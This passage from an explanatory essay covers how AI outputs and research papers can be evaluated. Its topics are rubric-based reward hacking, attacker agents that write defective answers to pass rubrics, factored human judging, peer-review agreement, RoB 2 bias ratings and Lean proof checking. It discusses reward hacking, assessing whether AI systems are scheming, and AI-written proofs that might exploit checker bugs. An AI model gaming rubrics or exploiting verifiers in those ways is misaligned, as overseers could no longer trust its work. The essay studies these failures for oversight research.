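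Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of decline. They trained a model on medical rubrics, with a fairly accurate model doing the scoring, and then asked three stronger models to compare its answers with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) than the original's but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

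About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% was on errors and other things it should avoid. It's easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead. The same is true of research papers, where a checklist can require an error bar or a statement of assumptions much more easily than it can name every way of making a comparison unfair.

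Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to the missing criteria, though their evidence is correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes it to the weighted sum. Its own results leave room for both explanations, because most of the loss remained when that rule was changed and the criteria were kept.

Leike and colleagues hoped a second AI system could point out missing questions, and researchers have since tested versions of this idea on rubrics.

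*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacker agent to write a bad answer meant to meet every criterion in a rubric. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms that it is seriously defective, another agent repairs the rubric. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

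They measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt did so 70.1% of the time, and the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. The rate was only 71.7% when the system looked for loopholes without writing an answer that exploited them, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric. Looking for loopholes therefore helps a little, but writing a bad answer that passes the rubric helps much more. For research papers, this would mean having an AI system write a flawed paper that passes every check.

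*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) develops new criteria by looking for omissions in an answer that a model has written to satisfy every existing criterion. A separate reviewer, shown only the task and the answer, lists what is still missing, and a further step turns these omissions into new criteria. The resulting rubrics agreed with expert rubrics 9% more closely than those of the best rival method. This figure is for the whole procedure, which also selects and removes criteria, so it doesn't show how much the search for omissions contributed.

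Finding the missing questions may be easier than recognising which ones matter. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had a model write criteria for reviewing the documents in business deals. On four test tasks, its full pool covered 87.6% of the criteria that senior professionals had written. When the system chose 60 criteria without seeing the professionals' list, they covered only 34.9%. Choosing 60 from the pool with the list in hand was enough to cover the full 87.6%.

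The system chose criteria crudely, favouring those that resembled many others in the pool, so it could drop a rare but important one. The matching also relied on an AI judge. Still, a non-expert with a long list of possible questions about a paper also has to choose which to keep. Searching the documents in new ways, such as following one company's name through all of them, raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria as before added at most 1.5 points.

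Experts still write better lists of questions than AI models do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, cites a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved the accuracy of leading models by an average of 27%. A non-expert judge may therefore do best with questions that specialists wrote in advance for a whole class of papers and questions that AI systems add about the particular paper.

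### Broad and overlapping questions

A poor list of questions, or rubric, can make a judge less accurate than having no list. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose the better answer in 350 pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, and 42.9% of the time with a rubric that a model had written after seeing only the task.

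Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, raised it to 73.3%. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the task and eight sample answers, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, the model divides it into narrower ones.
3. The system discards criteria that repeat others or that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the system has rejected a set number of proposals. It then gives less weight to criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together.

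In the Slowstep tree, asking "How many settings did the authors try for each method?" separates careful comparisons from careless ones. "Are the experiments convincing?" would be too broad, because many papers would pass.

The last step deals with double counting. Two questions about the same weakness give it twice the weight, and two questions that share an error repeat the error. Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of preferring the worse answer is at most

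exp(−S²/2V)

where S is the total weighted evidence that the criteria give for the better answer, on average, and V is the variance of their combined errors. For m equally good criteria with equal weights and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, S²/V is proportional to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). This is the same formula as Kohli's for a panel of models. Twenty criteria with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.4 independent ones. The proof assumes that every criterion favours the better answer on average, which naive rubrics often fail to do.

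However, most of the improvement came from giving the model sample answers before it wrote the rubric, a simpler step than decomposition. This raised accuracy from 42.9% to 66.8%. Dividing and filtering the criteria raised it to 70.0%, and adjusting the weights raised it to 73.3%. A helper that writes questions about a paper should probably see several other papers of the same kind first.

### Correct parts and an overconfident whole

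*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that correlation is a basic problem for decomposition. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, is one of its co-authors. The paper examines a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. This research would end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

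A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A task is fuzzy if it lacks such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree, as they might about what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

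Scientists eventually corrected that mistake through further experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this process, since people might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system. They also expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Training for human approval leaves the mistakes that people overlook, and agents may make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for.

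An assessment can be wrong even if every research paper it relies on is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but they might all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper makes "not scheming" twice as likely relative to "scheming". Ten independent papers multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, so the risk falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers are worthless. The risk is then

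0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

which is about a hundred times higher, although nobody has made a mistake in any single paper.

Such links can arise because the AI agents share training data and internal settings, because human reviewers share biases, or because the whole field uses the same methods. Some are hard to detect, since three results can be linked even if no two of them are. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how each lands and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the problem, but people would then have to trust whoever chose them.

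Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing scalable oversight methods may fail here for two reasons. Some sub-questions remain fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to the behaviour of another. The methods also have no satisfactory way to combine correlated probabilities. Debate, for example, mostly treats a claim as a deductive argument whose steps either hold or don't.

Supporters of decomposition can reply that a person who judges the evidence as a whole faces the same correlations, usually without noticing them. Dividing the judgement lets evaluators ask about them directly. For example, a non-expert with a helper can check whether all three Slowstep experiments use the same code for the standard method. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and say it is an open question how often this is true in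 safety research. Adjusting weights, as Shen and colleagues do, is a less complete answer to the problem of correlations. It detects criteria whose scores move together across many answers, but a false assumption behind all ten papers would not produce that pattern.

The strongest reply is that some verdicts don't need the errors in their steps to be independent. The stability condition in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of debate allows for correlated errors. If a conclusion requires five steps, and each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. This works for Slowstep's proof, where every lemma has to hold, provided each check is reliable enough.

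But this reply doesn't cover conclusions that rest on an accumulation of weak evidence. A judge who allows that the ten papers may in effect be one paper can lower the risk of scheming only from 50% to 33%, which is what one paper supports. To go lower, someone has to judge how independent the papers are, which is a fuzzy question.

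## People who judge one part at a time

The protocols and combination rules described so far work only if people can answer the small questions correctly. In 2020 the research organisation Ought tested whether they can, with human judges and no AI, in an experiment called *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The experiment used factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument, whereas the judge of a debate usually reads the whole exchange.

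### Claims about film reviews

In this experiment, an expert was someone who had read the whole text. Each expert read a random review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false. The case was a tree with the main claim at the top, narrower supporting claims below it, and quotations from the review under each of those. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step, for instance by showing that a supporting quotation was misleading out of context.

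The judges had not read the review. Some saw the main claim with the narrower claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the narrower ones were. Others saw one narrower claim with its quotations and estimated how likely that claim was to be true. For comparison, Ought asked people to judge main claims directly from quotations, and with no evidence.

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. The divided trees had about four steps each, and at least four people judged every step. Across all the versions, Ought collected 2,722 judgements. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed. To decide whether a step passed, Ought compared a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates with a chosen threshold.

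| What each judge saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The main claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of a divided tree | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct. With divided trees, the procedure accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

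These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each row of the table after seeing the data. It looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.8. Two other settings for the divided trees gave a precision of 0.60, with accuracies of 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim. The precision of 0.91 is also based on only 11 accepted claims, and a second false accept would have lowered it to 0.83.

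The best setting was extremely strict. It used the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate, and a threshold of 23%. Each divided tree had about 32 judgements, so one sceptical judge could often get a claim rejected. The strictness helped because the judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. They also disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended heavily on whose estimate counted.

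The experiment doesn't show that dividing an argument helps. Judges who saw only an undivided main claim with its quotations were already well above chance. Accuracy was only slightly higher with an added layer of narrower claims (0.69, compared with 0.65), and Ought says its results do not establish a difference. Some judges of the divided trees also saw more text.

### Why judges accepted false claims

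Ought examined nine false accepts from one of the less strict settings. Judges did not notice that important evidence was missing in eight of them, and a single step was still too complex in eight. Most had both problems.

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience despite China's ban. The reviewer was in fact pleased to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. The narrower claims were that the review emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, that it emphasised the film's criticism of Chinese communism, that it described a politically charged reception, and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread despite the ban. Together they look like a strong case for the false claim, but none of them shows that the politics excited the reviewer.

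The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and no quotation could show that the argument was missing something. The judges had to find the gap themselves by comparing the main claim with four similar statements, which is difficult. Ought suggested letting the second expert object in their own words and dividing such steps further, but had not tested either remedy. The same problem would arise if the Slowstep paper's abstract claimed that the method works for all neural networks. A helper that could only quote the paper could show the judge three successful experiments, but could not explain that three are not enough.

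Sometimes the evidence was too spread out to quote. One review described a group of activists as "rich kids" and "brats", and the expert falsely claimed that they were high-school students. Remarks scattered through the review suggested that they were older, but it was hard to find a short quotation that proved it. Spread-out evidence also caused false rejects. A critic can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without ever saying so, and a few short quotations will not convey this. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 false rejects that Ought examined.

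The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and they chose claims that suited a tree of this size. Claims from another source could be harder to judge this way. More importantly, the judges lacked the text, not the expertise, so any of them could have judged the claim alone after reading the review. But a non-expert who reads all of the Slowstep paper still can't tell whether its proof is correct. Ought hoped to move on to larger trees and to subjects the judges did not know, though in its later work it mostly divided questions among language models instead of people.

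### How often two expert committees agree

Reviewers of scientific work have split their evaluations into separate questions for much longer, and on harder material. Expert agreement on a single overall verdict is a useful baseline for judging whether the questions help. NeurIPS has measured this agreement twice, each time sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment. Reviewers wrote a free-form review that was supposed to cover originality, quality, clarity and significance, then gave the paper one overall score from 1 to 10. The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Leike cites the resulting 77% agreement as a sign that evaluation works.

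But the conference rejects most papers, so two committees can often agree just by both rejecting a paper. The two committees made 401 acceptances in total, and 203 of these (50.6%) were for papers that the other committee rejected. The 2014 experiment had almost the same result. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that one committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

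A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 acceptance rate, would agree 64.9% of the time. The actual committees agreed 77.0% of the time, so the kappa for 2021 is (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or about 0.34.

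Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers why the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline. Others described real differences of opinion about a paper's value or the seriousness of its limitations. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. Decomposition should help most with these missed problems, because it ensures that somebody asks about each one. It helps less when the committees differ about a paper's value.

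Much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from differences in what they value. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, shared quality and personal opinion accounted for almost equal amounts of the variation (1.28 and 1.27). They also warn against treating agreement as the goal, because two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but still make bad choices.

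### Separate scores and structured reviews

Cortes and Lawrence suspect that some of this personal opinion comes from reviewers weighting the same criteria differently. Suppose two reviewers of Slowstep agree that it deserves 4 out of 10 for rigour and 8 for originality. One gives rigour three-quarters of the weight and arrives at 5, just below the line for acceptance at NeurIPS. The other gives originality three-quarters of the weight and arrives at 7, which means "accept". Cortes and Lawrence propose that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the committee agree on a rule for combining the scores.

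They didn't test this proposal, but their data suggest that a narrower question can produce less agreement than a broad one if it is a matter of opinion. In 2014, reviewers also answered a separate question about whether each paper might have a major impact. The two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their overall scores. The difference may partly reflect the format, since a choice between two answers gives less detail than a ten-point scale.

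The reviewers' answers to the separate question about impact still contained information that their overall scores did not. Among accepted papers, the impact answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citation counts, while the overall scores had no significant correlation (0.05). A correlation of 0.16 is weak, and citations are a poor measure of quality.

*Structured peer review* (Malički and Mehmani, 2024) says that funders set fixed criteria for reviewing grant proposals more often than journals set them for peer review. This doesn't show that the criteria improve decisions. A fair test would take reviewers' scores for the same proposals, both by criterion and as a whole, and compare them with how the research turned out.

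In a 2022 trial of structured review, the publisher Elsevier added nine questions to the review forms of 220 journals. The questions covered, for example, whether the methods were detailed enough to repeat the study and whether the data supported the conclusions. Malički and Mehmani analysed the reviews of 107 papers at 23 of these journals, with two reviewers per paper.

| Question | How often the two reviewers at least partly agreed |
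|---|---|
| Does the structure or writing need improving? | 72% |
| Do the authors state the study's limitations? | 67% |
| Could someone repeat the study from the description? | 60% |
| Do the data support the conclusions? | 53% |
| Are the statistics appropriate and well described? | 52% |

Reviewers agreed least on the questions that matter most to whether a paper is right, even though the measure counts "yes" and "yes, but change this" as partial agreement. The question about statistics also covered controls, sampling and reporting, so two reviewers could answer it differently because they were thinking of different things.

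The two reviewers made exactly the same final recommendation for 41% of the papers, compared with 31% at the same journals from 2019 to 2021. The questions may have caused this improvement, but Elsevier did not assign papers to the new form at random. About half of the reviewers also pasted in what looked like an ordinary full report, so many of them had probably formed an overall opinion before they reached the questions.

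The form's clearer benefit is that reviewers cover more topics. Those ordinary reports typically dealt with only four of the nine topics, while 92% of reviewers answered every question on the form. Reviewers who choose their own topics also choose different ones from each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which covers 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points the first had raised.

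It is uncertain whether better coverage keeps bad papers out of journals. *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* compares retraction rates under different kinds of peer review. Retractions were rarer when reviewers filled in a form with specific questions than when they received loose guidance, but they were also rarer when reviewers received no guidance. Some of the extra retractions after loose guidance were for fake reviews and authorship problems, which more specific questions about the science would not have prevented.

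### Rating the risk of bias in medical trials

Medicine splits up evaluation in much more detail. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, recommends a tool called RoB 2 for judging whether a flaw in a randomised trial could have distorted its result. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) explain in *RoB 2* that even the first version of the tool avoided questions about a study's "quality", because that word is poorly defined and covers features unrelated to bias.

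RoB 2 divides the risk of bias into five domains:

- how the trial assigned patients to treatments
- departures from the planned treatment
- missing results
- how the researchers measured the outcome
- whether they picked which result to report

Each domain has several signalling questions, which are meant to be fairly factual. Raters answer each one "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and an algorithm turns the answers into a proposed domain rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. According to *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), the overall rating is the worst rating in any domain, although "some concerns" in several domains can add up to high risk. Raters may override the RoB 2 algorithm if they give a reason.

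*Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much can depend on one answer. The team rated trials of remote therapy for alcohol and drug problems, in which some patients dropped out before the end. For such trials, one RoB 2 question is whether there is evidence that the missing results did not bias the outcome. The team reasoned that patients who disappear have probably gone back to drinking or taking drugs, so they answered "yes" or "probably yes" if a trial had counted its dropouts as relapses, which allowed a rating of low risk. If a trial had instead used multiple imputation, which estimates missing results from the available data, they answered "no" or "probably no", and this meant high risk. A team that trusted multiple imputation could give the same trial the opposite rating, and D'Souza and colleagues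 say no general rule settles the matter.

Cochrane added the signalling questions partly to help raters agree more. With the original tool, their agreement was sometimes little better than chance. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two outside reviewers re-rated 109 physical therapy trials without seeing Cochrane's ratings. The kappa between their overall ratings and Cochrane's was 0.02, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

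RoB 2 did not solve the problem. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four people rate 70 trials independently. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) tested a remedy on 16 trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. After four raters had tried the tool on five of the trials, the team wrote instructions, specific to this disease and treatment, for answering the signalling questions.

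| Overall verdicts compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| RoB 2, 70 trials | 0.16 |
| RoB 2, five cannabis trials, before the instructions | −0.15 |
| The same five trials, after the instructions | 0.11 |
| The other 11 cannabis trials, after the instructions | 0.42 |
| NeurIPS 2021, accept or reject | 0.34 |

Kappas from different tasks are only roughly comparable. NeurIPS compared whole committees, which average out some individual differences, while these RoB 2 figures measure agreement between single raters. Still, experts who used a detailed list of questions and an algorithm did not clearly agree with each other more than experts who gave one overall verdict.

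The combination rule is part of the reason. Suppose a trial is sound, and two raters each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a high risk in any one of the five domains, independently. They disagree about a given domain 18% of the time. But each of them passes the whole trial with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so they disagree about the overall rating

2 × 0.59 × 0.41 ≈ 48%

of the time. In the ratings of 70 trials, overall agreement was indeed lower than agreement in four of the five domains. The highest was 0.45, for how the trial assigned patients to treatments. A rule that rejects a paper for any fault therefore makes the verdict depend more on who happens to be judging.

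Shared instructions seem to improve agreement between raters a great deal, though the evidence comes from a few trials. Raters on the same team, who can settle on shared interpretations, also report much higher agreement. Two raters reached a kappa of 0.91 in *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport*, a review of health programmes. Such a pair may agree partly because they share assumptions, so a high kappa within one team doesn't show that another team would reach the same ratings or that the ratings are correct.

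Instructions also take a lot of time to prepare. The cannabis team spent about 40 hours trying out the tool and writing theirs, although the time to rate a study then fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. Without such preparation, people often ignore how the tool divides the question. RoB 2 is meant to rate one result at a time, because a trial might measure deaths reliably but pain badly. D'Souza and colleagues cite a survey of 267 reviews by teams outside Cochrane, in which 81.7% wrongly gave each study a single overall rating.

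### Judges with less experience

Almost everyone in these studies of reviewing was an expert. If experts struggle with the narrow questions, non-experts may do worse. Even the RoB 2 raters, who were experienced in reviewing medical evidence, knew too little about the subjects of the trials, and this was one of their main difficulties. Although the evaluation had been divided into narrower questions, a rater still had to know something about addiction to decide what a missing result meant in a trial of addiction treatment.

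Training can make up for some lack of experience. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, four people with no experience of rating bias used the original Cochrane tool on 56 trials of physical therapy for knee pain. The researchers randomly assigned them to minimal training or intensive, standardised training. Their agreement (kappa) with experienced raters ranged across items from 0.10 to 0.81 with minimal training and from 0.41 to 0.90 with intensive training. Intensive training helped most on the items where beginners had done worst, but with only four people, differences in ability could explain part of the gap.

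The best evidence that narrow questions help less experienced judges comes from Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a paper about a randomised trial. After a short online course, each used a tool called COBPeer to check one paper. The tool covers eight items from CONSORT, a standard guideline for reporting trials, and breaks each into points that the paper should state. The junior researchers also used it to check whether the authors changed the trial's primary outcome, the main result they had said in advance they would measure. Pairs of experienced reviewers supplied the correct answers.

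Chauvin and colleagues compared the beginners with the journals' own reviewers, who averaged 2.5 per paper. On average, the beginners classified 6.39 of the nine items correctly, while the journals' reviewers classified 5.03 correctly. The next table shows the share of real problems each group caught and the share of satisfactory items it did not flag.

| Item | Beginners: problems caught | Beginners: satisfactory items passed | Journal reviewers: problems caught | Journal reviewers: satisfactory items passed |
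|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight CONSORT items | 86% | 61% | 20% | 77% |
| Trial registration | 89% | 95% | 11% | 88% |
| Harms to patients | 97% | 8% | 10% | 75% |
| Change of primary outcome | 61% | 77% | 11% | 98% |

Across all nine items, the journals' reviewers raised concerns in 19% of cases with a problem and 20% of cases without one, so their comments were almost no help in identifying deficient items. But nobody had asked them to check these items, and they had the rest of the paper to assess.

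The beginners' results varied with the question. They were excellent at checking whether a paper gave its trial registration, a simple matter of fact. When checking how papers reported harms, they caught nearly every problem, but only because they objected to nearly every paper. COBPeer counts an item as incomplete if any one of its points is missing, which probably contributed to these false alarms. The experienced reviewers who set the correct answers objected only to gaps that would hinder someone trying to use the trial's results, and a list of points doesn't include the expertise needed to make that judgment.

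These beginners were also far from laypeople, since about 89% were physicians and about two-thirds had some training in appraising trials. Most of the questions they answered were about whether a paper stated something, rather than whether the statement was right, and software can increasingly check the former. They missed 39% of the problems on the primary outcome question, which required comparing the paper with an outside record, compared with 14% across the eight CONSORT items.

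Chauvin and colleagues changed several things at once. The beginners had narrow questions, training and a single job, and the journals' reviewers had none of these. An experiment that isolated the effect of division would need two groups with the same papers, training and time. One group would answer divided questions and the other would give a single verdict. If the experimenters deliberately added flaws to the papers, they could measure which group was right, not just which agreed more. Elsevier's trial lacked a comparison group, and the RoB 2 studies measured agreement between people using the same questions. Ought's comparison of divided and undivided arguments is the closest to this design, and it found no clear difference.

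## Proofs, formatting and citations: what machines can settle

Experts often disagree even when they answer narrow questions with detailed instructions. Computers can settle some questions, and proofs are the clearest case. Li and colleagues proved that spot checks by people save little work when every step of an argument has to be right, but a computer can check millions of steps if someone writes the argument as a formal proof.

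Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most papers. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026, AI systems became able to translate whole papers into formal proofs. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, the most popular language for formal proofs among mathematicians.

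To judge a formal proof, a non-expert needs to know whether the formal statement means the same as the paper's English claim, whether the definitions behind it are right, and whether the proof relies on extra assumptions. The non-expert doesn't need to follow any of the proof's steps.

### What people still have to check

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. Xena's 2026 blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short piece of Lean code seems to express the same theorem using "natural numbers". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

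Nobody could prove this version, so the computer would expose the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. The Slowstep theorem, for example, should say:

there is a C such that, for every T, f(x̄) − f* ≤ C/√T

Suppose the formal version reverses the order:

for every T, there is a C such that f(x̄) − f* ≤ C/√T

Now C can be different for each T. A useless method that always leaves the loss 5 above its lowest possible value would satisfy the bound with C = 50 after 100 updates, because 50/10 = 5, and with C = 500 after 10,000 updates. Any method would pass, so the theorem would be worthless, but Lean would still accept a correct proof of it.

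Extra assumptions can cause the same problem. Someone translating Slowstep's second lemma might get stuck at its doubtful step and add the assumption that the size and direction of an update are independent. Lean would then accept the lemma, but if the assumption is false, the theorem would not apply to Slowstep. A helper can list the assumptions in plain English, and the judge can compare them with the paper's description of the method.

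Assumptions can also enter a proof as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Anyone could "prove" a theorem in one line by adding an axiom that asserts it. This trick is easy to catch because Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones.

The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends stricter checks for them. People who supervise an AI system they don't trust need the same precaution.

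Reading a formal statement takes less training than writing a proof. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to later check that AI systems had translated his papers correctly. But Taylor is a mathematician who already knew what his theorems should state. A non-expert judge would have to learn the subject's definitions as well as the formal language, or rely on someone who knows them.

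### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with a four-page note but no paper to review. Reading the proof's 17 million lines at one line per second, without a break, would take a person more than six months.

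The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the community's blog, explains how members answered four questions that Xena had set out nine days earlier.

| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics |
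| Does the code compile (run through Lean without errors)? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted it |

The answer to the first question is especially convincing because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so they can't have tailored it to the argument.

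Compiling a proof as large as the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at that proof, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores.

The fourth question matters because a bug in Lean could let a false proof through. Lean has had such a bug, and an AI system might find and exploit another. Other people therefore wrote several of the independent checkers in other programming languages. Two more come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if the usual axioms of set theory are sound. The community also ran the checks on an exported copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

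Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check with the help of an AI coding tool. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker then went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

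On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length, without changing the statements. Rubinstein ran six checkers on this version, and all accepted it.

Agreement between these checkers is much better evidence than agreement between language models, which tend to misjudge the same questions, as Kohli found. A proof checker applies fixed rules to every step, so two of them will accept the same false proof only if both have a bug that lets it through. But all the checkers use the same formal statement, and none of them can check whether it means what people think it means.

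### Longer statements and partial proofs

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case because it is famous and Mathlib already contained the definitions it needs. Other statements rely on definitions that few people have examined. In 2026 the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. According to Xena, the definitions that matter to the statement are contained in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

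Xena describes Axiom's success in proving the statement as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition often makes a statement false and so impossible to prove. But a successful proof wouldn't rule out a mistake like the reversed order in Slowstep's theorem, which makes the statement easier to prove.

Formal code can also omit a paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so a non-expert who assumed that the theorem had been checked because it came with Lean code would be wrong. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never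 said that the code covered every main theorem.

### A correct theorem with a faulty written proof

A formal proof shows that a theorem is true, but reviewers usually have to judge the proof printed in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate the difference with a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their deliberately faulty proof factors this as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Setting x = 0 is enough to see the mistake, since p(0) is 1 and the product is −1. They asked an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, to translate this proof into Lean. It found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true and the code compiled, but the written argument was still wrong.

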